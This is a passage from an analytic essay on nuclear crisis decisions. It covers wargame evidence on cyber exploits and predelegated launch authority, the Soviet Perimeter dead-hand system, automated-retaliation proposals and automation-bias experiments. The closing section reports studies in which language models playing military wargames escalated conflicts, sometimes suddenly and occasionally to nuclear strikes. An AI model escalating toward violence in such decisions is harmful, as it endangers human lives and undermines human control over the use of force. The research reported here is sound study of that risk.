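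Other scholars expect uncertainty to make players cautious, because players who do not know what a cyberattack would do will avoid gambling on it. The remaining prediction is that confidence is more dangerous than uncertainty, because a team that believes it can disable the enemy's weapons has less to fear from retaliation. Fear of retaliation was the most common reason for restraint in Pauly's Cold War games. If a team thinks its exploit has a 90% chance of blocking retaliation, its expected loss from retaliation falls by 90%.

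### Alerts, cyberattacks and launches

No team chose a nuclear attack in the first scenario. Most relied on diplomacy and sanctions, and a third put their nuclear forces on alert. In the second scenario, 85% of teams ordered air attacks and 81% put their nuclear forces on alert, but only 9% used nuclear weapons.

| Condition | Teams in each scenario | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Cyberattack on the enemy's nuclear command, second scenario | Nuclear attack, second scenario |
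|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 30, then 26 | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 27, then 24 | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 30, then 23 | 28% | just over 30% of all teams without an exploit | 0% |
| Neither | 28, then 24 | 28% | (included above) | 0% |

Every team that used nuclear weapons had an exploit. The percentages in the last column correspond to three and five teams, eight in all. (Eight of 97 is 8%, but Schneider and colleagues report 9%, so one of the figures may be off by a team.) The article gives no significance tests. By a rough calculation, if exploits made no difference, all eight launches would fall among the 50 teams with exploits only about 0.4% of the time, so the link between exploits and nuclear use is unlikely to be due to chance.

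The evidence on alerts in the first scenario is weaker. About 39% of teams with an exploit chose an alert, compared with 28% of the others, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. In the second scenario, almost 90% of teams with exploits went on alert, and teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so.

Fear of a weak command system clearly did not produce a rush to launch. But only 23 teams with a vulnerability but no exploit played the more dangerous scenario, and the absence of launches among them is still compatible with a launch rate of up to 12% at the 95% confidence level. The teams with neither an exploit nor a vulnerability did not launch either, so the launch count alone cannot show that vulnerability reduced nuclear use.

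### Whether the exploit made teams overconfident

Schneider and colleagues attribute the riskiest behaviour to overconfidence, but part of it has a simpler explanation. Teams with an exploit had read that it would probably work, so they had good reason to rely on it. A tool that blocks retaliation also makes attacking less dangerous, even for players who judge the tool accurately.

The plans of teams that had no exploit are better evidence of overconfidence. Just over 30% of these teams planned a cyberattack on Other State's nuclear command in the second scenario, although nothing in their materials described such a weapon. One team based its whole strategy on the attack. Many teams with a vulnerability also planned to patch it or show that their system was resilient, even though they had read that nobody knew how to fix it.

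Schneider and colleagues find it striking that players trusted their own exploit but dismissed the enemy's, because the two handouts used nearly identical wording. The one difference was that the handout presented the success of the team's own exploit as a fact, but the success of Other State's exploit as Other State's own assessment, which had reached the team through an intelligence report. A careful reader could reasonably trust the second claim less. Making both claims equally direct, or both second-hand, would test overconfidence more cleanly.

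Teams also included the exploit in plans for much larger attacks. In the second scenario, 43 teams described a counterforce campaign. Twenty relied on the cyberattack, 19 combined it with other means, such as air strikes or special forces, and four planned to attack the weapons without it. One team with an exploit planned to disable the enemy's nuclear command, destroy its weapons by conventional means, retake the lost territory and force a surrender.

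These figures partly reflect the researchers' definition of counterforce, which includes cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. Any team that used an exploit it had been given therefore added to the count. The 19 mixed campaigns are more revealing because they went beyond what the exploit alone could do. Schneider and colleagues do not say how many of those 19 teams had received an exploit and how many had invented one. If many had invented theirs, the cyberattack may have been part of an aggressive plan the team already wanted rather than the cause of it.

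Players most often said they used the exploit to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many also considered it less escalatory than other options, particularly because it was covert. But an opponent that lost control of its nuclear weapons during an invasion could take this as a sign that a nuclear strike was coming.

Fear did contribute to some of these attacks. One team with both an exploit and a vulnerability wrote, "We must assume our NC3 system is compromised", and planned to attack the enemy's system to buy time. In the first scenario, teams with both used their exploit about half as often as teams with only an exploit, apparently because they felt exposed. In the second scenario, they used it slightly more often, 92% compared with 82%, though the difference could be chance. A vulnerability may therefore be more dangerous when a team can act on its fear without launching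 nuclear weapons.

In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, Schneider says that uncertainty about cyber operations confused players, made them anxious and slowed them down, the opposite of what she had expected. She now thinks war is more likely to start with a deliberate attack by a country confident of success than with a misunderstanding.

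Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, favours a command system that no attacker can be confident of disabling. She argues that a network with a few large hubs and few routes between them is a tempting target, because destroying one hub may bring down the rest. Many small hubs with several routes between them would survive more damage. They would also reduce central control and add expense and complexity, and the complexity could make an accident more likely if the same network also carried conventional military traffic. These are hypotheses, as the wargame did not vary the network's design.

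### Why vulnerable teams held fire

The surveys help explain why teams with only a vulnerability did not launch. Of the players on those teams, 60% said after the first scenario that the vulnerability had restrained their use of nuclear weapons, and 48% said so after the second. Only one team with a vulnerability had a majority who said the vulnerability had encouraged nuclear use. That team also had an exploit, and most of its members said the exploit had influenced them too.

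Some of this restraint came from doubt about whether the weapons would work. One player wrote, "we didn't think we'd be able to with their cyber exploit". Another suspected that Other State had already broken into the command system. Repairing the system would remove these players' reason for holding back.

Other players gave reasons for restraint that would still apply if the command system were fixed. One, from a team with a vulnerability, called firing nuclear weapons "a Rubicon we did not want to cross first". Another wrote that nuclear weapons were for a second strike only, and several wanted to avoid nuclear war or mass deaths. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the taboo on nuclear use remains strong. Ludvik's doubt about whether the reasons in Pauly's games can be separated also applies here.

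Preferring a second strike is also different from refusing to launch. A player who will not fire first but wants to be able to fire back must ensure that retaliation remains possible after the enemy attacks. If he does not trust his command system, he needs another way to ensure this.

### Giving launch authority to commanders and machines

Schneider and colleagues report that "many teams" dealt with the vulnerability by giving launch authority to lower levels of command, and that some wanted to automate it, but they give no count. Neither choice was among the 16 actions on the form, so teams had to think of it and write it in.

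In the published quotations, at least five of the 60 teams with a vulnerability (about 8%) describe some form of predelegation or automation, four in their plans and one in a survey answer. The true share could be much higher because the researchers chose the quotations as illustrations. More teams would also probably have chosen these measures if the form had included a box for them, just as offering a "don't launch" option led more people to choose it in Weiner's survey experiment.

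Schneider's impression is that players often tried to automate their launch capability completely. Andersen's 2023 Atlantic article, *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, reports that they did so with "surprising regularity" and that this unsettled Schneider more than predelegation did. Andersen's description of the game puts the US president and his cabinet in the basement of the West Wing, but the players led an invented country, and only about half the teams had the vulnerability he describes.

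The teams recorded two reasons: they wanted to be able to retaliate even if the leadership lost contact with the weapons, and they wanted Other State to know it. One team planned to emphasise "dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces" so that the enemy would see a first strike as suicidal. Another planned to announce that every nuclear site, including the submarines, had authority to retaliate if Our State suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war, so a conventional defeat would also have led to nuclear war.

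A serious argument supports what these teams did. If retaliation no longer depends on a fragile communications link, a leader under threat can wait, and the enemy gains less by attacking the link. In the launch threshold, L falls back towards its original value. Schneider and colleagues accept that such measures may ease the pressure to strike first, but warn that they also raise the risk of a launch by accident or misunderstanding.

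The method also has practical problems. Orders to delegate have to travel through the network that the team distrusts, so they must go out before the enemy disrupts it. An order to cancel the delegation has to use the same network, so it may fail in the situation that the delegation was meant to cover. Automating the launch may leave the original weakness in place, since, as War on the Rocks points out, attackers might hack computer systems to start a nuclear war between their enemies.

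It is often unclear what the teams thought they were ordering. Andersen notes that players seldom explained how automation would work or whether anyone could install it before the crisis ended. The quoted plans are even vaguer. "Dead hand orders" could mean a computer that fires by itself or standing instructions to submarine captains. One team planned to protect its command system by "disabling to bring to an autonomous level", which could mean software or independent local commanders. The plan to give every site launch authority most naturally refers to the people at those sites. Schneider and colleagues read some of these plans as removing humans from the decision. They may be right, but the quotations are too ambiguous to confirm it.

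### Declining to launch and arranging a launch

The clearest plan came from the first scenario, in which no team chose a nuclear attack. A team with both an exploit and a vulnerability authorized lower commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on Our State's nuclear command system. The team intended to tell Other State this.

This team counts as one that held fire, yet its plan could have started a nuclear war without any further decision by the cabinet. In the same scenario, 45% of the teams with only an exploit attacked the enemy's nuclear command. If one of them had faced this team and its cyberattack had succeeded, this team's commanders would have had orders to respond with nuclear weapons, even though neither cabinet had ticked the box for a nuclear attack. The warning to Other State might have prevented this, but only if the other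 team had believed it.

A commander who has authority to launch after losing contact must work out why the link has failed, like the isolated warning officers in the LessWrong game, but he has much greater power. The second scenario gives a rough idea of how ambiguous that silence would be. About 44 of the 50 teams with an exploit attacked the enemy's nuclear command, and eight teams chose a nuclear attack. Even if all eight also used the exploit, at least 36 of the 44 attacks on the command system came without a nuclear strike. If these proportions held in a real crisis, a commander who lost contact through such an attack could put the chance of a nuclear strike at no more than 18%. The possibility of an ordinary equipment failure would lower that estimate.

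In the Texas National Security Review podcast, Schneider gives an example of such a judgement going right. She was a junior officer in South Korea in the early 2000s, watching for a North Korean invasion, when a track on her screen appeared to be moving south. A more experienced colleague explained that few sensors were working at that hour and that they tended to fail in that way. She could then discount that signal without distrusting everything else. She thinks that with today's many sensors she would believe either everything or nothing. An isolated commander might also have no experienced colleague to ask.

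Predelegation leaves a person who can refuse to launch. If a machine launches when preset conditions are met, the last human decision is to switch it on, and the player who makes that decision doesn't yet know what the evidence will be. He may be unwilling to order a strike in the present crisis but still approve conditions that a cyberattack or a broken cable could satisfy. Researchers who count only the strikes players order would record him as restrained, even if the machine later launched.

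Predelegation also suffers from the unilateralist's curse, because each extra commander with the power to launch raises the chance that one of them will do so by mistake. A single automated system avoids this problem, but one fault in it could launch the whole arsenal.

### Volunteers, group decisions and plans on paper

Random assignment makes the comparisons between conditions fairly trustworthy, but it does not make the players representative of national leaders. They took part through universities, military colleges and a nuclear laboratory, and later online. More than half were senior professionals, and at least one was a former head of state, but only 16% reported nuclear expertise. The 9% launch rate describes these volunteers in this scenario and should not be used to predict what a government would do.

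Deciding in groups probably lowered that rate. One head of state reported being "overruled and impeached" for pushing to use nuclear weapons. A player on another team wanted to disable the enemy's ability to retaliate and then launch an overwhelming nuclear strike, but his colleagues refused. Participants in the Nuclear Biscuit had no colleagues who could overrule them, and neither does a US president. Researchers could measure the group's effect by giving the same scenario to some people alone and to others in teams.

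The game was also short, with both scenarios taking about three hours. Players seem to have understood what they read. In a comprehension check, 97.5% of participants in the online version answered correctly, compared with 73% of people who took the same material as a survey. But no opponent responded to their plans, so a team that attacked Other State's nuclear command never had to deal with the reaction. Schneider and colleagues accepted this to make the teams comparable, and note that many plans contained "if-then" instructions for later moves.

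Those instructions make the outcomes harder to classify. One team with an exploit planned a cyberattack, followed by an ultimatum that gave Other State three hours to withdraw or face a nuclear attack. A tick in the nuclear attack box could mean either a decision to strike or a threat that the team hoped never to carry out. Delegated launches could also happen without a tick in the box.

The largest gap is that no player took the role of someone who had received delegated authority. The Hoover Institution, where Schneider runs the project, has finished collecting data but publishes the game materials for others to use. A new version could add boxes for predelegation and automation, require teams to specify what would trigger a launch, and then have another player act as a commander who has lost contact. The cause could be a nuclear attack for some commanders and a cyberattack or a fault for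 others, and none of them would be told which it was. Their decisions would show how often people refuse to carry out a launch arranged by a cabinet that appeared more cautious.

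## Whether an automated system could reproduce the restraint

Some teams in the International Crisis Wargame wanted machines to retaliate for them, but they seldom explained what would trigger the retaliation. Anyone who built such a system would have to specify the trigger in advance, and that choice would determine how the system responded to a false alarm.

A machine could take over different parts of a launch decision. An assessing system reads sensor data and estimates whether an attack is under way. An advising system also recommends a response. With either of these, a person can still refuse to launch. A launching system needs no further decision by the leadership, so only this design is automated retaliation. Because it also has to assess the warning, it could start a war over an error that an officer might have caught if the system only made assessments.

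### The Soviet Perimeter system

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a partly automated launching system called Perimeter, better known as Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe these steps:

1. Someone switches the system on.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors monitor Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether its communications link to the leadership still works.
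4. If the link is dead, the system assumes that the leaders are dead too, and passes launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

In Schwartz and Horowitz's account, an official makes the final decision. War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* mentions no such official. It says that loss of contact with the leadership leads directly to the launch of missiles that transmit authorisation codes to the nuclear forces, which then fire. The two accounts may be compatible on this point, because the official could be the person who launches the transmitting missiles. But they also disagree about the trigger. Schwartz and Horowitz describe an explosion followed by loss of contact, whereas in the War on the Rocks article loss of contact is enough.

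If Perimeter required an explosion, the false alarm of 1983 could not have triggered it, because no warhead landed. If a lost communications link was enough, a cut cable or a cyberattack might have triggered it. Even under the stricter rule, the sensors could detect an explosion but could not identify its source, so a single nuclear explosion of unknown origin in Moscow could have met both conditions.

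*America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) says that Soviet leaders meant to activate Perimeter only if they feared losing control of their forces. It also cites Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s and described the system as improved and still working. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) is more cautious. It notes the secrecy around the system and says only that Perimeter "allegedly" remains active.

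Perimeter, like the delegated authority in the wargame, may have made leaders more patient by assuring them of retaliation, but this benefit would last only as long as the system did not act on a mistake.

### The proposal for an American counterpart

Lowther and McGiffin, two specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated system of its own because presidents had less and less time to respond to an attack. A RAND engineer they quote estimates that a hypersonic cruise missile would take perhaps six minutes from launch to impact. Stealthy cruise missiles might destroy parts of the command system before anyone detected them.

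Under their proposal, the president would choose responses in advance, and artificial intelligence would detect an attack, select the matching response, and direct the forces. They point out that this goes well beyond Perimeter, because the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming weapons. It would launch on warning, whereas Perimeter, at least in Schwartz and Horowitz's account, would launch only after an explosion.

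They also considered three alternatives: building forces more likely to survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains; striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming; and stationing missiles close to adversaries, to put them under the same time pressure and give them a reason to negotiate. They objected to relying on survivable forces partly because many Americans would die in the first strike. Automatic retaliation has the same drawback, because it cannot stop the warheads that trigger it, so either approach saves those lives only if it deters the attack.

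About five years later, they gave more detail in War on the Rocks. After the election, the president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would detect an attack and show the president the option closest to his earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would authorise that option itself. The president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary that he had done so. Several differently designed algorithms would have to agree on each assessment, and people would step in if the algorithms disagreed.

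Lowther and McGiffin say that having the president choose responses in advance avoids giving artificial intelligence decision-making authority. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) had described their original proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. Each description is partly right. The president decides how to respond to each kind of attack, but in automatic mode the software determines whether an attack is happening. The president's earlier choices therefore offer no protection against a false alarm.

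In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) disputes the claim that warning time is running out. He writes that over a long route, Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile and would give leaders more warning. He adds that Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo could threaten ports but not command centres far inland, and that cruise missiles fired from submarines could reach Washington quickly but have been able to do so for decades. This last point is weaker than the others, since the missiles can still be a serious danger even if they are not a new one.

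His alternatives are more persuasive. The United States could use mobile command posts, restore mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft, or give submarine captains sealed letters of instruction, as Britain does. These measures make waiting safer without relying on a machine to distinguish real warnings from false ones.

### Holding back on false alarms and answering real attacks

A machine that never launches is easy to build and would never start a war by mistake, but it could not retaliate. It is harder to build one that does not launch on a false alarm but still responds to a real attack.

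To be 95% confident that an automated system would launch on fewer than one in 1,000 false alarms, engineers would need to see about 3,000 false alarms in a row without a launch. At the 1979 rate of 78 conferences a year on possible threats to North America, collecting that many cases would take about 38 years. Even then, the engineers would not know how the system would respond to a real nuclear attack, because no records of one exist. They could simulate attacks, but only the kinds they had thought of.

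People who doubt a warning usually look for independent confirmation. A machine can do the same if it has two sensors that work on different principles and a rule that both must agree. Several algorithms that read the same infrared data do not provide independent confirmation, even if their designs differ. Suppose each of three algorithms raises a false alarm on one occasion in 1,000. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together once in a billion occasions. But if sunlight on high clouds produced a convincing image of a launch once in 10,000 occasions, all three could be wrong together that often, which is 100,000 times the rate for independent errors.

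Requiring agreement also makes a system more likely to miss real attacks. If each algorithm independently detected 99% of attacks, all three would detect only about 97% of them. The other 3% would go to a person who might have no time to deal with them.

Lowther and McGiffin want to keep the existing check between satellites and radar, which is a much better safeguard than using several algorithms. But the check works worst against the cruise missiles that worry them. O'Brien notes that these missiles give off little heat at launch and can fly routes that radar does not monitor well. A machine that required a warning from both sensors might miss them, and one that required a warning from only one would be easier to fool.

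Petrov also asked whether the attack made sense, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. A programmer could turn this into a rule, such as ignoring attacks by fewer than ten missiles, but an enemy who discovered the rule could aim nine at the command posts. A system could instead estimate from data how an enemy would behave, but its estimate would depend on who chose the data. Schwartz and Horowitz cite VRYAN, a Soviet program for assessing the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their belief in American aggression, and its bias contributed to their alarm over a NATO exercise in 1983.

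People can also misjudge an enemy, as the VRYAN officials did. But a person on the spot has the advantage of being able to consider something nobody planned for. One warning officer in the LessWrong game stopped relying on his missile count after reading the generals' promises, but the rule he had left with a moderator used only the count.

O'Brien also expects adversaries to flood the system's sensors with false data before a war, then attack the sensors and communications links once it begins. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a computer's mastery of the board game Go, but O'Brien replies that a Go player can see every piece on the board. A nuclear system would have to interpret missing data as well as false data. It could not safely ignore lost sensors, because an enemy could then blind it before attacking, but if it treated a loss as a sign of attack, an ordinary fault could help trigger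 a launch.

Waiting is the easiest of these behaviours to automate, because psychological pressure doesn't affect a timer. Choosing how long to wait and what probability of attack should justify a launch is harder, because both depend on circumstances such as how many submarines are at sea and how likely an attack was before the alarm.

The earlier example of invented sensors shows why a threshold fixed in advance is dangerous. Suppose the machine launches at 90%. If it is set to assume a 1 in 10,000 chance of attack before any alarm, one alarm raises the estimate to 9% and the machine waits. If someone changes the setting to 1 in 100 during a crisis, the same alarm raises the estimate to 91% and the machine launches. If nobody changes the setting back after the crisis, one alarm will still trigger a launch, even though the real probability of attack is only 9%. Automatic mode makes this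 problem harder to avoid because the president would switch it on during a crisis, when a high setting seems justified and deception is most likely.

The remaining behaviour is doubting the warning system itself. Software can check for faults that engineers have anticipated. For example, it could have recognised the meaningless missile numbers that appeared in June 1980 if someone had written a test for them. Unanticipated faults are harder to detect. Petrov grew suspicious because his alert had passed its automatic checks so cleanly, but an ordinary program would have treated every pass as evidence that the alert was genuine.

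Engineers can also design software to detect unfamiliar data and refer them to a person. This works for many tasks, but it would not separate false alarms from attacks, because a real nuclear attack would be as unfamiliar to the system as a new kind of fault.

### The case for automation

These weaknesses do not prove that people would do better. Most participants in the Nuclear Biscuit launched despite hearing that the alarm might be false. With the invented sensors, a program that applied Bayes' rule correctly in peacetime would have held fire after a single alarm, regardless of pressure from officers. Machines do not panic or tire, and Lowther and McGiffin see machines' lack of emotion as an advantage.

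Their peacetime planning session also has merits. A president might choose more wisely in a calm discussion than with only a few minutes to decide. His advisers could include "don't launch" among the responses to every scenario, and including that option made people more likely to decline to launch in Weiner's survey experiment. The president could get these benefits without automatic mode by holding the session and still making the final decision himself.

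Software could encourage restraint by improving assessment, even if it never recommended a launch. O'Brien, who opposes an automated launch system, gives an example from 1962. The United States had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a base that stored nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis. During the crisis, military leaders had been planning to bomb and invade the island. Software that linked the photographs in time could have warned them that they might face nuclear weapons there.

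Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green made a broader version of this argument in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise it, artificial intelligence could quickly process large amounts of sensor data, and faster, more accurate warning could give leaders more time to consider a response. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* also notes the shortage of real data on nuclear war for training such systems, and the risk that people will trust them too much.

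On Blair's timetable, a president has about eight minutes to choose a response. If software shortened the earlier steps by three minutes, he would have eleven. But radar could not detect the missiles any sooner, so only satellites would have detected anything during the extra minutes. The extra time would be useful for discussion, but a president who used the faster briefing to decide earlier would have weaker evidence.

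Speed is also more dangerous when machines can act by themselves. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes, though the market recovered. If two rival countries had systems that could launch by themselves, a mistaken launch by one could trigger the other before either government understood what had happened.

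### Whether a person in the loop preserves restraint

One compromise is to let machines assess and advise but require a person to order any launch. If the machine mistakes a false alarm for an attack, the person prevents a launch only by rejecting the machine's assessment. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output, makes that less likely. People can also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than their own judgement.

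Wehsener and colleagues describe a tabletop exercise in which the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group in California, found that players distrusted machines. The players advised a leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. In successive rounds, they considered adding artificial intelligence to their nuclear command system, responding to a rival that had done the same, combining data streams, and using software to support decisions and targeting. They also faced attacks on the decision-support software.

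Players expressed more confidence in human advice than in machine advice. Some argued that leaders know roughly how far to discount a human intelligence report but not how far to discount an algorithm's output. Others warned that people may overestimate human intelligence. Some suggested treating the systems as demonstrations instead of fully deployed equipment, and telling the adversary that the systems were still under development. Wehsener and colleagues recommend further research on the size of the gap in confidence.

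Distrust of machines would encourage restraint if software reported an attack that was not happening. But if the software correctly reported no attack and a frightened officer insisted that there was one, players who trusted the officer more would be more likely to launch. Something similar happened in 1988, when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

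Experiments can measure whether people follow a machine's advice, as well as whether they say they trust it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

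Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched most often when the advice came from an extensively tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still being tested, they followed the algorithm more often than the human. The estimated chance of switching on an algorithm's advice was 20% for people with the least background in artificial intelligence, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of the subject may therefore make people more willing to rely on a machine.

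Switching answers is an imperfect measure of automation bias because some people who switched were correcting a mistake. Participants also had little reason to insist on their first answers, since they averaged only 2.65 correct in five practice rounds, or 53%, when guessing would have produced about 50%.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the answer against a guide. For these rounds, Kahn and colleagues separately counted how often people switched to wrong advice from an algorithm, which members of the public did in 9% of trials.

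Overall, the cadets changed their answers less often than the public, at 14% against 23% in the paper's summary statistics and 6.5% against 11.6% in its discussion of the results. In the second set of figures, cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not, whereas the public's rate hardly differed between the two. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with artificial intelligence helped the cadets decide when to rely on advice.

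Skill at the task could also explain much of the difference. The cadets scored 77% in practice, compared with 52% for the public, and Horowitz and Kahn had already found that people who did better in practice switched less. Officers have no equivalent practice for nuclear warnings, because they can learn from thousands of harmless detections but never get feedback on a real attack.

Making the warning system more accurate could weaken his judgement. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more errors from automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Warning staff currently deal with many false indications. If better software removed nearly all of them, staff would get less practice at doubting the system and have more reason to believe the rare false alarm that got through.

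A person also adds little protection if everything he knows comes from the machine's display. To catch the machine's error, he needs raw data or another source, time to examine it, and permission to disagree. None of these experiments gave participants a nuclear warning or asked them to launch anything, so they show how people can misuse advice but not how often an officer would approve a mistaken strike.

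### Threats that depend on removing judgement

Governments might want an automated system because it would lack restraint. An enemy may doubt that a leader would start a nuclear war, but fear of the consequences would not stop a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more convincing by surveying 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024, and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024.

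In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Everyone first read a vague warning, then an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance disobeyed. In one version, Putin kept control of the launch decision, and in the other, a computer would launch when Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. Members of the public read only one version, but the politicians read both.

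The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the explicit threat that left Putin in control.

| Response | Public, first survey | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | About 12 percentage points higher | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Strong opposition to defying it was 20%, compared with 10.9% | Support for defying it was about 9 points lower |
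| Estimated chance of an accidental Russian launch | About 13 points higher | 1.6 points higher, not statistically significant |

The second public survey used milder wording and dropped the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

The politicians' answers suggest that the advantage is limited, since they thought a computer was barely more likely than Putin to carry out the threat. Even so, some were less willing to defy the computer, perhaps because they were more uncertain about what it would do or because nobody can bargain with it. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend building such systems, but warn that other countries might be tempted to.

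An automated system that waited for proof of an attack before acting on a sensor warning would be safer, but it would give up some bargaining power. A country that wanted only to guarantee retaliation could accept such a slow, cautious system, but one that wanted to frighten an opponent into backing down would have a reason to remove the safeguards, or at least to hide them.

### What governments have promised

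According to Schwartz and Horowitz, China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have made policy commitments to limit artificial intelligence and automation in nuclear command. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz's list does not include Russia, which inherited Perimeter, or Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and India.

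On 19 October 2026, India's representative, Manish Tewari, told the United Nations General Assembly's disarmament committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The General Assembly had already passed a resolution led by Mexico on the dangers of artificial intelligence in nuclear command. Okdiario's *Mexico achieves an unprecedented victory at the UN* (2026) gives the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Such resolutions express a political position but do not bind governments.

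Kahn and colleagues quote a separate declaration on military artificial intelligence, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. It says states should train personnel to understand a system's limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Training alone may not be enough if the software controls most of what those people see. Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, said in October 2026 that it was difficult to identify the point at which people lose control as artificial intelligence spreads into areas such as early warning (ETV Bharat, *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI*, 2026).

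A promise that humans will decide also does not specify when they must decide. It would allow Perimeter if an official in a bunker made the final choice. A government could even claim that Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode complied, because a president had selected the responses months earlier. The promise would exclude that design only if it required a person to decide after the warning arrived. It would also have to guarantee that person some evidence that had not passed through the same software, to protect against automation bias.

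## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play a whole wargame because they can read a briefing, write out an argument and pick a response from a list. They can also play it thousands of times, which no group of officials could do. Finding out whether their choices reveal anything about people requires a direct comparison. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made one in *Human vs. Machine* by giving human experts and language models the same crisis.

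### Human experts and models in the same crisis

The 214 human players had backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence or academia, and formed 48 teams. Each team acted as senior US officials advising the president in 2026. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats are crowding an American carrier group near Taiwan and have fired on a helicopter. The president's priorities, in order, are to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

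In the first move, teams recommended rules for opening fire, including whether a new AI-enabled defence system should choose targets or fire by itself. The researchers randomly varied how accurately the system had assessed threats in tests (70–85% or 95–99%) and how well its crew was trained. By the start of the second move, the president had switched the system on regardless of the team's advice, and it had killed Chinese militiamen. Teams then planned a response to China, which either called for calm or moved to take control of the sea and air around Taiwan. The options ranged from diplomacy to invasion, and none was nuclear.

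Three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) played the same two moves. In each simulated game, one model wrote a whole team's conversation and then filled in the team's form. Each model played 80 games in the main comparison.

GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three models, chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. "About as often" means only that the difference was not statistically significant. With 48 teams and 80 games, a difference on an action chosen half the time would have to reach about 18 percentage points to be significant, so some of the matches may hide real differences.

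Where the models differed from people, the direction varied. In the first move, all three were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI system choose targets while a human decided whether to shoot. In the second move, all three were more inclined to increase weapons production.

Lamparth and colleagues also removed the president's priorities from the briefing to test their effect. With the priorities included, GPT-3.5 ordered fire on Chinese vessels about 17 percentage points more often. GPT-4 chose to hold fire unless fired upon about 24 points less often, though it did not fire more often. Avoiding escalation came last on the president's list, and the models' choices seem to have followed the first two items.

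The models were poor at imitating different kinds of people. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the team's choices. The simulated players also rarely disagreed, even when instructed to. Longer conversations raised the models' aggressiveness score, but the score is debatable because it counts gathering foreign intelligence and deterring an attack as aggressive.

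One result relevant to ambiguous warning is that neither the human teams nor any of the models responded detectably to the accuracy of the defence system, although the less accurate version would misjudge up to three threats in ten. This is weak evidence that people ignore a machine's error rate, because with about 24 human teams per version, only a gap of nearly 30 points or more would have been detectable.

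*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested language models in a wargame with no human players. In each game, one model controlled all eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and never mentioned a simulation in the prompts. All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and most did so even when the game began without a conflict. Nuclear strikes were rare. Rivera and colleagues warn that details of the prompts probably affected the results.

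Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced the models they tested. However, Lamparth and colleagues' study still offers a comparison with human teams, which the later studies lack.

### Payne's tournament

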